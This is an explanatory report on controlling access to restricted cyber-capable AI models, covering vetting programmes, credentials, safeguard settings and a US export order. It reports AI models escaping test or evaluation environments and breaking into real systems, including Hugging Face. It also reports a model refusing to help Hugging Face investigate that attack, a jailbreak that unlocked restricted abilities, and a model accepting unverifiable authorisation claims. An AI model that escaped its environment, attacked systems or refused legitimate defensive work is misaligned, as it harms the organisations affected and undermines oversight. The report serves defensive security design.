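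The cloud row covers two dangers. Partners use the model through their cloud accounts, and the cloud companies' administrators may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that supply its computing. That follows if the weights are readable on those companies' machines. The developer should therefore split this row in two, with one owner for partners' accounts and another for administrators' access.

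Evaluators need the model without some of its safeguards so they can measure what it can do, which makes a mistake in their row matter most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that were running without cyber safeguards and got onto the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside evaluator's system. The models then broke into real computer systems. No outsider gained access to the models, but the developer had evidently been wrong about how the evaluator's system connected to the outside world.

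A register that listed only endpoints would omit backups of the model, because nobody can query them. But a thief who copies a backup has the weights. RAND says more generally that spare copies remain a way in even if the developer has secured everything else.

Suppose nobody had written the last row. In February, before the restriction, an engineer set up a test server so that colleagues could try the new model, and posted the password in a group chat. The engineer has since left. In April the developer announces that only approved organisations may use the model, and its security team adds an authorisation check to every endpoint listed in the register. The test server isn't listed, so it still accepts the February password from anyone who remembers it.

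The omission affects later work because the team that installs blocking classifiers and the people who review the logs both rely on the register. If a former contractor starts using the test server, no one sees the requests. If an outsider warns the developer, staff cancel every credential in the register and report that they have closed all known routes, but the contractor still has access. The developer has no control over this route even though each team has done its job properly. Anthropic also left a route uncovered, according to The Next Web. Until April 2026, its blocking classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

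The developer is more likely to find a forgotten server in records it keeps for other reasons than by asking people to list their servers. A server that can run a large model is expensive, so it appears on a bill. The storage system may have recorded each copy of the weight files, and the accounts department knows which vendors it pays. Anything in those records that is missing from the register needs to be added or switched off.

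The developer can also make unlisted routes harder to create, for example by setting its weight storage to release copies only to servers listed in the register with a named owner. An engineer who had not registered a test server would then be unable to copy the model to it. Without such a control, the register depends on people remembering to update it.

A register can list every route and still describe one incorrectly. Listing the contractors' platform would not by itself have prevented the access in April, because the contractors' key opened models outside their assigned work. The credential column should therefore list the models each credential opens, and the row's owner should check this by trying the credential on models it is not meant to open.

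## Choosing who may use the model and when to admit more

Once a developer knows every route to its restricted model, it has to decide who may use the ones it keeps open. Because defenders and attackers can send identical requests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vet applicants. They can reliably confirm some conditions of access, such as whether a user has a hardware key, but they rely mostly on the applicant's honesty for others, such as a promise to test only systems whose owners have agreed.

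### How the three companies admit users

Anthropic seems to have chosen the members of Project Glasswing for the software they maintain or the services they run. The project's successor, the Cyber Verification Program, relies more on written conditions, such as its limit on users.

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added tiers for people who could also show that they worked in cyber defence, and it now calls the programme Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes some of the company's general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cyber work and lets users develop exploits.

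In July, Google gave a cyber model to governments and selected partners without publishing how it chose them (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). It was more open about the Fairwind Program, which it launched on 2 September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) listed the groups that Google would admit first. Gemini 4 Argon reached selected Fairwind partners on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

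| Programme | Who can join | Checks on applicants | Permitted work | Users inside an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing and its successor | Mainly organisations that maintain critical software or provide critical infrastructure | In the successor's top tier, the organisation attests that it runs background checks | Finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source code | Up to 25 in the successor's top tier |
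| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Defensive work on systems that users own or have permission to test | People and projects that the organisation's administrators select |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Stronger verification and a separate approval | Penetration testing and exploit development, also with permission | As for Daybreak Blue |
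| Fairwind | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms first | Google examines the organisation's security history and ethical record | Defensive and academic research, including malware analysis and authorised attack simulations | Internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams |

OpenAI's checks on individuals are the most specific. An applicant needs a paid account and a physical security key that holds a secret nobody can copy to another device. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The applicant then has to prove their identity, and OpenAI considers the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The hardware key makes an account hard to steal, and the identity check gives OpenAI a real person to hold responsible, but neither would stop someone who applies under their real identity and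 intends to misuse the model.

Approval for one tier or model doesn't carry over to the next. A Daybreak Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. In late November, Daybreak Blue users still had Astra only with its standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on giving them the advanced cyber functions. A developer that grants access in small steps can learn from one group before admitting a larger one, but its customers may find it hard to plan.

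Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, invited their owners to apply again and apologised for the disruption, but did not explain the fault. If the fault had let unqualified people in, removing access was the right response. OpenAI could do this only because it knew which approvals depended on the faulty check. A developer should therefore record why it approved each user.

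Google vets organisations and lets them choose which employees may use the model. Google DeepMind requires partners to limit access to their internal security teams, give each user a separate login and track what employees do with the model. Users must also log in with a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture. Letting partners choose the users is sensible because a hospital, unlike Google, knows who belongs to its security team. But Google then depends on the hospital to update its list of users when someone changes jobs.

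OpenAI, like Google, bars customers from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders. Customers also may not build Daybreak into products that their own customers use. This matters for security firms, which spend much of their time protecting other people's systems. A firm may use Daybreak to test a client's network with the client's permission, but it may not give the client access to the model.

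None of the three companies can easily verify that a user has permission to test a system. The code in a request doesn't show who owns the software or whether the owner has agreed to the test, so a user who claims to be testing an employer's network might be attacking a stranger's. Classifiers may stop the most obvious cases, but for the rest the developer relies on its vetting to have admitted honest people.

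### Why the number of users matters

Any approved user might share access or have it stolen, so each user added makes a leak more likely. Suppose a developer admits 50 organisations with 50 users each, and each user has a 0.1 percent chance per year of sharing or losing access. These figures are invented, but 0.1 percent is not especially pessimistic, since it means 999 in 1,000 users get through the year without sharing or losing access. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one leak a year among the 2,500 users is 1 − 0.999^2,500, or about 92 percent.

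The table varies these assumptions, though the leak rates are still invented. Its last row combines Project Glasswing's size after June, about 200 organisations, with its successor's top-tier limit of 25 users.

| Organisations | Users in each | Yearly chance per user | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
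| 50 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 200 | 25 | 0.1% | 5 | 99% |

To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10 percent, a developer could admit only about 105 users at the original leak rate. If it kept all 2,500, each user's yearly chance of a leak would have to fall to about 1 in 24,000. Few organisations could guarantee that rate for their staff, so a developer with a large programme should expect leaks and limit what one leaked account can do.

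The figure is probably too high because it treats leaks as independent. A thief who breaks into one organisation's login system might take all 50 accounts at once. If an organisation's users always leaked together, and each organisation had a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, the yearly figure for the programme would fall to about 5 percent. But this assumes that an organisation with 50 users is no more likely to leak than a single person, which is hard to believe, and each leak would expose 50 accounts.

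The calculation also treats all leaks alike. An engineer who lends an account to a colleague has broken the rules but probably hasn't given a criminal access to the model. Outsiders may be as harmless as the Discord group was said to be, but a developer cannot assume so, and after the first leak it no longer knows who is using the model.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long the restriction lasts. In the original example, the developer has an even chance of a leak within about 14 weeks. If it needs the restriction for only a month, it can have a longer list than if it needs the restriction for a year.

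### The US order of June 2026 and the problem of checking nationality

A short list of permitted users is of little use if the developer cannot tell who belongs on it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for every customer.

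Americans lost access even though the order did not require it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The network address behind a request suggests which country it came from, and a payment card shows where the customer banks. Neither would show that an engineer working in Boston was French and therefore covered by the order.

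Checking account holders' passports would have solved only part of the problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through their employer's internal tools or through AI agents. When a request comes from the employer's software, the model's provider cannot tell which person made it. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. The employer might therefore also have to check which of its staff can use each tool. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

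*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found what it said was a jailbreak that gave Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos 5. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the matter. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view, since the order had taken its best models off the market.

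Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. If a jailbreak let Fable 5's users carry out attacks, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. The government presumably chose the nationality rule because export law let it act quickly against foreign access. As a result, American defenders also lost access to the model.

The Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's models in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported. Anthropic no longer had to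 know where each of their employees was born, only which organisation an account belonged to, which it already recorded.

Lutnick's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. A list of approved organisations could hardly have restored it in its original form, because Anthropic had released it to the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had promised new classifiers to counter harmful cyber requests. For a time, these would also send some routine coding work to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also agreed to give the government access to models before release. The nationality check was never built, because the government withdrew the rule that required it.

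A developer could avoid much of this trouble by asking, before it adopts a rule, where the information for the check will come from and how quickly it can become wrong. A rule that users must work for an approved organisation depends on that organisation's staff records, which go out of date whenever someone leaves, while a rule that users must be defenders depends on a judgement about their intentions. When a government imposes the rule, the developer may have no time to ask these questions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, so Anthropic needed to be able to remove an organisation at short notice.

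Governments may draw up more of these lists. Gold reported that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. A government knows more about foreign spies than a developer does, which is an argument for consulting it, but it may leave out useful defenders for reasons unrelated to security.

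### How much time a restriction gives defenders

Restricting access is worthwhile only if attackers cannot soon get a similar model elsewhere. Happe and colleagues consider GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, which suggests that attackers can. In June, 54 security professionals asked the US government to lift its order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, arguing that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could already find insecure code equally well (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

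Open-weight models further weaken the case for restriction. In *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco's security blog, Bianco (2026) argues that these models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made the leading closed models worth using despite their restrictions. An attacker can choose one that seldom refuses, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or remove the safety training from another. Bianco adds that state-sponsored attackers switched to models they ran themselves after developers banned them from closed ones.

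These claims don't all concern the same ability. Finding a flaw in code is much easier than taking over a company network without help, and Mythos Preview was unusual in the UK institute's tests for its ability to take over a network. Bianco compares general reasoning, which may be a poor guide to skill at writing exploits. So a restricted model may keep its lead at the hardest attacks for some months after public models have caught up on routine flaw-finding. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months seems a reasonable upper limit.

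The argument for restricting access is that even a short delay is useful. Flynn calls this delay an adaptation window, in which trusted organisations can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities. When Google launched Argon, it said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). If the software's maker can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it, patients are safer, even though attackers will have a similar model by spring.

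How much a delay helps depends on how fast people repair flaws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approved users find 1,000 serious flaws in the first month and maintainers can repair 100 a month. After three months of restriction, 700 of those flaws are still open. Maintainers could repair another 300 in three more months. Admitting more people to search for flaws would only add to the backlog, but admitting more people who could write and test repairs would reduce it. Project Glasswing had a similar backlog in the spring.

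There is a good argument for admitting the maintainers of widely used software first, because a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it, including organisations that never had access to the model. A bank that uses the model on its own internal programs mostly protects itself. Google includes major technology platforms in its first groups partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised use.

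The length of a restriction also depends on what the developer is restricting. Google released Argon to paying customers about two weeks after giving it to selected defenders. Two weeks is too short for most hospitals to install a patch, let alone for a maintainer to write one. But the public version has cyber guardrails, so the two-week gap matters less than how well those guardrails hold. If an attacker can get round them, the defenders' head start has largely ended, regardless of who is on the approved list.

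### What exclusion costs defenders

Defenders outside these programmes can usually still use a guarded model, but it may refuse to help when they urgently need it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco recounts that Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate the attack, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Hugging Face works with such models every day, so it could switch quickly, but a town council's IT department would probably take longer.

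Bianco calls this a safety penalty. Analysts who get a refusal have to do the work by hand, while attackers using an unrestricted model face no such delay. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. The advice is sound, but a defender who switches to an open-weight model no longer sends requests that the developer could monitor, and may not come back.

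The admission rules also exclude some capable people. Independent researchers cannot normally apply for Daybreak Red, even though many write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy probably makes it harder for a criminal to learn how to pass, but an honest applicant who fails has no way to correct a mistake. Fairwind applicants must be Google Cloud customers, a requirement that reflects how Google sells its services more than whether an organisation can be trusted.

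Suddenly withdrawing a model also harms defenders, who come to depend on it once they have it. The signatories of the June letter warned that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while their adversaries were advancing quickly. William Wright, head of the security firm Closed Door Security, had not signed the letter but told Poireault that such an abrupt cut would cause chaos for partners in critical industries. Some of the signatories sell security products and had a commercial reason to want the models back, but the withdrawal still disrupted organisations that had planned their work around Mythos 5.

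A developer can reduce these problems without opening the unrestricted model to everyone. It could approve incident responders in advance, so that a hospital under attack could call a firm that already had access. It could let excluded organisations send their most important code to an approved team for examination. It could also let applicants appeal to a person when an automated check rejects them. Each measure requires staff, and none would reach every defender who needs such tools.

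### When to admit more users

The case for admitting more users becomes stronger as the restriction nears the end of its useful life. Suppose the developer with 2,500 users expects a rival to publish a comparable model without safeguards in three months. At the invented rate of 0.1 percent per user a year, it has about a 46 percent chance of a leak before then. Admitting another 500 people raises that to about 53 percent. The extra risk is probably worth taking if they are maintainers who can repair flaws during those three months, but probably not if they would only search for more flaws.

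Once a rival has published its model, the restriction mainly keeps defenders out, unless the restricted model is still clearly better at attacks that matter. The developer should test this by running both models on the same realistic networks, rather than rely on general rankings or either company's claims. It should also compare its model with the best open-weight model, because attackers can run that one without anybody watching.

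The developer has less reason to hurry if its model remains well ahead and maintainers are repairing flaws steadily. It can then admit users in groups, beginning with those whose repairs protect the most people, and wait between groups to see whether accounts leak or users make requests they shouldn't. CNA reported in October that Google would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners. When a programme adds hundreds of organisations at a time, the developer can learn from each group only if it can tell their users apart and someone reviews what they do.

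Removing users is harder than admitting them, because removed users keep the exploits they have already obtained, and a hospital that relied on the model will be less safe without it. A developer that is unsure about an applicant might therefore first offer a limited trial, with a few named users and access that ends on a set date unless renewed.

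## Enforcing the list of users with credentials and authorisation

A trial with named users and an end date works only if the server checks the user list and the end date on every request. The server also needs a credential that reliably shows who sent the request, or it may look up the wrong person.

### The checks on one request

Suppose an analyst at an approved hospital has found what looks like a flaw in the hospital's appointment software and wants a restricted model to confirm it. Her program sends the endpoint her question, the model's name and a credential. Before running the model, the server should work through the checks below in order and stop at the first failure.

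| Check | What the server establishes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who holds this credential, and whether it is still valid | A thief with a valid credential |
| Device | Whether the hospital manages this computer | Malicious software on that computer |
| Network origin | Whether the request comes from a registered network address | Someone relaying requests through a hospital machine |
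| Entitlement | Whether an entry lets this analyst use this model today | An entry that somebody forgot to delete |
| Purpose | Whether her grant covers this kind of work | A user who lies about the work |
| Safeguard setting | Which classifiers apply to her grant | A setting that somebody entered wrongly |
| Rate limit | Whether she or the hospital has sent too many requests | Slow, patient misuse |
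| Log entry | A record of all these results, including refusals | Anything that nobody reads |

Checking which network a request comes from is useful only in combination with the other checks. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Authentication*, customers can restrict their API keys to listed network addresses, so a key copied from the hospital would not work from a thief's home. But an intruder could still send requests from inside the hospital's network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends an approach called zero trust, in which the network a request comes from is never enough on its own to make the request trusted.

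The purpose check is the weakest, because the server has little evidence of the user's purpose beyond what the user says. Leaving the judgement to the model is risky. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model did.

The developer can instead grant each user access for a specific purpose. Anthropic divides its verification programme into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws. Red Team Access is for penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. The tier also sets how much the classifiers allow, so they should block a Defense Access user's request for an attack tool, whatever reason the user gives.

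A narrower interface can more firmly restrict what customers use a model for. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. In Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, a customer selects a collection of code for Mythos 5 to scan and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. A dishonest customer could presumably still scan a copy of somebody else's open-source program for flaws, so the product is better at limiting what users can obtain than whose software they can examine.

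Rate limits should apply to the whole organisation as well as to each person. Suppose each user is allowed to send 200 requests a day and each request yields one transcript. One account would need 50 days to collect 10,000 transcripts, roughly the number in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, but 25 accounts working together would need only two days. However, a low limit is awkward for honest users because an AI agent may send hundreds of requests during one investigation.

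### Refusing whatever nobody has allowed

The server should accept a request only if an entry in its list of permissions expressly allows it, so that a newly launched model starts with no users. If the server works from a list of forbidden combinations instead, every existing credential opens the new model until somebody remembers to forbid it. The server should also refuse requests when it cannot reach its database of permissions, even though honest users will lose the model until the database is back.

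Anthropic follows this rule for most of its business customers. *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that nobody in an approved organisation has access until an administrator attaches the grant to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account with its own members. The grant then applies only to requests from workspaces that meet its conditions. The administrator can't choose the default workspace for the cyber programme and has to decide who belongs in a separate one.

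Customers on Anthropic's Team plan have less control over who gets access, because it turns on automatically for every user. If two people in a company of 40 do security work, safeguards are also reduced for the other 38, who don't need the change. The harm is limited because Team customers can get only Defense Access.

An unpublished address or model name is no substitute for these checks. Everyone uses the same one, so the developer cannot withdraw it from one person and has no record of who has learned it. Names also follow patterns that people can guess. Anthropic says programmers request Fable 5 as "claude-fable-5", and anyone who has seen that name could try replacing "fable" with "mythos". In April 2026, outsiders reportedly found Mythos Preview with a similar guess.

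A server can at least avoid confirming that a guessed workspace exists. Anthropic sends the same "not found" reply when a caller isn't allowed to use a workspace as when the workspace doesn't exist. A guesser learns very little from this reply, but honest mistakes become harder to diagnose.

### What each kind of credential gives a thief

Credentials differ in how much a thief gains from stealing one and in how long it stays useful.

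| Credential | What a thief gains | For how long | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | Everything the group can do, under no one's name | Until it expires or somebody cancels it, which may be years | Very little, until cancelling it cuts everyone off |
| Per-person API key | One person's access | Until it expires, somebody cancels it or the person loses access | Everyone manages a key, and shared programs need their own |
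| Short-lived token | The access of one person or program | Usually minutes or hours | More setup, and work stops if the system that issues tokens fails |
| Hardware-bound key | Nothing from copying files; the thief needs the device and often a PIN | Until the owner reports it missing | Buying keys and spares, and occasional lockouts |
| Mutual certificate | One machine's access, if the thief copies its secret key | Until the certificate expires or the developer revokes it, often months | Issuing and renewing certificates, and outages when one lapses |

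Giving each person their own key makes it possible to tell from the log whose access a thief used, but the key's owner can still paste it into a chat.

Short-lived tokens suit programs that run without a person present. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a system in which a cloud platform gives a customer's program a signed statement of its identity, which the program sends to Anthropic. Anthropic checks the signature, compares the statement with a rule the customer has written, and returns a token for one workspace. The rule can set the token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with one hour as the default. The token can last at most twice the signed statement's remaining lifetime.

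A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, compared with three and a half days for a seven-day key. But a thief who takes control of the program can have it request new tokens indefinitely. A carelessly written rule might accept every program the company runs instead of just one. Anthropic warns that a permanent cloud password that can produce the signed statements may undermine the arrangement, because a thief can steal that password instead.

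A company that switches to one-hour tokens may still be using an old API key without noticing. Anthropic points out that its software looks for an API key before it tries a token, so a key left in a program's settings takes precedence. Anthropic advises customers to remove the key everywhere, confirm that the program is using tokens, and then delete the key from the account.

Hardware-bound keys are better suited to people. When the user logs in, the server sends a random challenge, a chip in the key signs it with a secret stored on the chip, and the server verifies the signature. The signature also depends on the website's address, so one made on a fake login page won't work on the real site. The highest of NIST's three levels of login security requires a secret that cannot leave its device.

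The hardware key protects the login but not everything after it. Once the user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to touch the key for every request. Malicious software on the computer can copy that token for use on another device. A developer that requires hardware keys should therefore keep sessions short and ideally have the server reject a token that arrives from another device.

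Mutual certificates identify machines. A certificate is a signed file that links a name to a public key. The customer's machine and the developer's server each present one and prove they hold the matching secret key. This works well for two companies' servers that exchange requests all day, but it doesn't show which employee started a request. If the machine keeps its secret key in an ordinary file, a thief can copy it.

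The best arrangement for a restricted model is probably hardware-bound logins for people and short-lived tokens for programs, with no shared keys. Anthropic is moving its cyber programme in this direction. Workspaces with Defense Access accept only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they accept none. Customers in the two higher tiers have to turn API keys off. Anthropic can enforce this because its console keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace meets the conditions. Anthropic still takes customers' word for some other requirements in those tiers, such as company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

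Limits on how long credentials last have to apply on every platform that gives access to the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that short-term keys last 12 hours by default on its version of Anthropic's platform. An administrator there must also give users a separate permission before they can use API keys, which is a useful extra check. A developer that wants one-hour credentials everywhere has to change the default on each platform.

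### Storing, replacing and cancelling credentials

A program's credentials should be kept in a secrets manager, which stores them in encrypted form, releases them only to approved programs and records each release. Anyone who opens a web page can read a key in its code, so Anthropic tells customers to keep the key on their own server and have the page send requests there. That server must check that each request comes from an authorised user, or any visitor can use the key without seeing it.

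To replace a key without interrupting work, an engineer creates a new one, installs it wherever programs used the old one, confirms that requests succeed and deletes the old one. Engineers can easily forget to delete the old key because everything already works. Anthropic also lets customers disable a key temporarily. This is useful when someone suspects a leak, because a false alarm then causes only a short interruption.

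Short key lifetimes can tempt people to work around them. Anthropic emails a warning before expiry only for keys created to last at least seven days, so a three-day key stops working without warning, perhaps during an overnight scan. An engineer woken by such failures may choose "Never" as the next key's expiry. An organisation can prevent this by setting a maximum lifetime, which removes the "Never" option.

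Whether a key keeps working after someone leaves depends on who owns it. According to Anthropic, a personal key stops working once its owner loses access to the organisation. A key that belongs to a service account, an identity created for a program, works until somebody archives that account. This is sensible, because a hospital's nightly scan shouldn't stop when one engineer resigns, but it means every service account needs a named person responsible for it. Anthropic's older workspace keys belong to no one and keep working after their creator leaves, so a creator who kept a copy can still use it from home.

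People who change jobs within an organisation are easier to overlook than people who leave, because their accounts stay valid. A tester who moves to the marketing team still has an email address, a laptop and a hardware key. The organisation has to remove the tester from the workspace with the cyber grant, and will probably do so reliably only if the staff database triggers the removal automatically.

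Anthropic lets administrators add people to the two higher tiers without a new application, but only from the team that the organisation named when it applied. Every account administrator also counts towards the limit, which is 75 people for Red Team Access. A firm with 70 testers and five administrators would therefore lose its special access if it appointed a sixth administrator.

Changes to the list may also take time to reach other companies' products. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, checks every two hours whether a customer who applied to Anthropic's programme has been approved. If Cursor learns of withdrawals on the same timetable, a removed customer could keep reduced safeguards for up to two hours. Tokens cause a similar delay. If the developer removes a user at 10:05, the user's token may still work until 11:00 unless the server checks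 the list on every request. For a restricted model, that check is worth the small delay it adds.

### Emergency access and approval by two people

Strict checks can lock out authorised users in an emergency. Suppose criminals encrypt the hospital's computers, including the system that handles logins. The analyst cannot get a new token, so she loses access to the model when she needs it to analyse the criminals' software.

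The hospital and the developer can prepare an emergency account. Two hardware keys might be kept in a safe, each with a PIN known to a different manager, so that neither manager can log in alone. The account would open one named model for four hours, without relying on the hospital's login system. Using it would immediately alert both organisations, and they would replace the keys afterwards. All the other checks, including the classifiers and the log, would stay in place. Without those limits, the account would be the easiest way in for anyone who got hold of its keys.

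The server should also require two people, each using their own account, to approve any change that extends access, such as adding a user, loosening a safeguard or turning off a log. Neither should be the person who requested the change. A bribed or careless administrator then can't admit an outsider alone. Removing access should need only one person, because a delay gives an intruder more time and the developer can reverse a mistaken removal.

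ai.rud.is lists two-party approval among the ten controls that Anthropic describes for its model weights, along with hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so the public cannot tell how firmly each one works. Two-party approval also has a familiar weakness. If a manager receives 50 requests a day, the manager will probably approve them without reading them. It works best for a small number of important changes.

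### One model under two safeguard settings

The safeguard setting matters far more for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 than it would for two separate models, because they share their weights. According to Anthropic, the same is true of their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. For these models, authorisation determines whether the server answers a request and how it treats that request.

Each request to Fable 5.1 goes through two stages of screening. First, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether they are blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. Even the public setting allows users to look for flaws in source code, so the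 restriction mainly covers exploits and other offensive work.

The setting greatly affects what a user can do. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers blocked Fable 5.1 so consistently that the company considers its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of the 16 steps in ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. An ordinary Fable 5.1 user whose account had the wrong setting could therefore get restricted abilities without using a server or model name that was off limits to them.

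Each user's record also needs a separate entry for each category of safeguard, showing how much of it is lifted for that user. A missing entry should mean full protection. In June, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cyber ones in place. The cyber programme does the reverse, and its three tiers lift different amounts. A single "trusted user" switch would give biologists help with exploits and penetration testers help with dangerous viruses.

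The server must take the safeguard setting from its own records, because a program can put any name or label in a request. When a request names Mythos 5, the server should only check whether that user is allowed the looser setting. Anthropic advises organisations to keep traffic from their own customers in a separate workspace without the cyber grant. If a security firm attached the grant to the workspace behind its public chatbot, every visitor would get the firm's reduced safeguards.

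Mistakes that loosen safeguards are harder to notice than mistakes that tighten them. An approved defender who gets the strict setting by accident will see answers from Opus 4.8 and complain. A member of the public who gets the loose setting will only find the model unusually helpful and has no reason to report it. The developer should therefore record the setting the server applied to each answer and compare it with the one the user was entitled to.

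That record must not depend on the setting itself. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the switch that turned off the classifiers against biological weapons also turned off the record of what they flagged, according to ai.rud.is. This helps explain how the mistake lasted eleven months.

A developer could lower the risk by running the two settings on separate groups of servers. The public endpoint would have no connection to the servers with loose safeguards, so one wrong database entry would not be enough to expose them. This would cost more, because machines reserved for a few hundred organisations would often stand idle while the public version was short of capacity. The extra cost is probably justified for a developer whose restricted and public models share weights.

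### A contractor who asks for the wrong model

Suppose a vendor has assigned a contractor, Maya, to rate answers from model A until 30 June. The vendor's website lists only model A in its menu. Maya uses her browser's built-in tools to find the message that the website sends when she submits a question, and she changes the model's name in it from A to B, which is restricted.

In the weak design, the website forwards Maya's message to the developer with a single API key, which all the vendor's raters share and which gives access to every model. The developer's server checks that the key is valid and that model B exists. Both checks pass, so model B answers. The log records the vendor's key, model B and the time, but not Maya's identity. Only the menu enforced the rule against using model B, and she has bypassed it.

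The sound design gives Maya her own hardware-bound login, and the website attaches a 15-minute token in her name to each of her messages. The website also has its own identity, which may use only model A. The developer's server verifies both credentials, then her device and network. It finds an entry for Maya and model A but none for Maya and model B, so it answers her request for model B with "not found" before that model computes anything. The log records her name, the model she asked for and the refusal, so someone can ask her about the request the same day.

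Suppose Maya then finds a flaw in the website and copies its credential. She still cannot reach model B, because the server allows only what both the website and the user may do, and neither may use B. If the vendor later gives the website access to B for another team, her own entry still blocks her. On 1 July she also loses access to model A, even if nobody removes her from the list.

Even the sound design would not stop a colleague who is authorised to use model B from typing in Maya's questions for her. The developer could detect this only from what the colleague asked, or if someone at the vendor noticed and reported it.

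## Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators

Contractors like Maya often use a model before any customer does, because the developer needs outside help to finish it. Raters at data-labelling vendors choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model on their choices. Red-teamers try to get the model to give harmful answers so that the developer can correct it before release. Evaluators measure what the model can do, and cloud companies run the machines that hold it.

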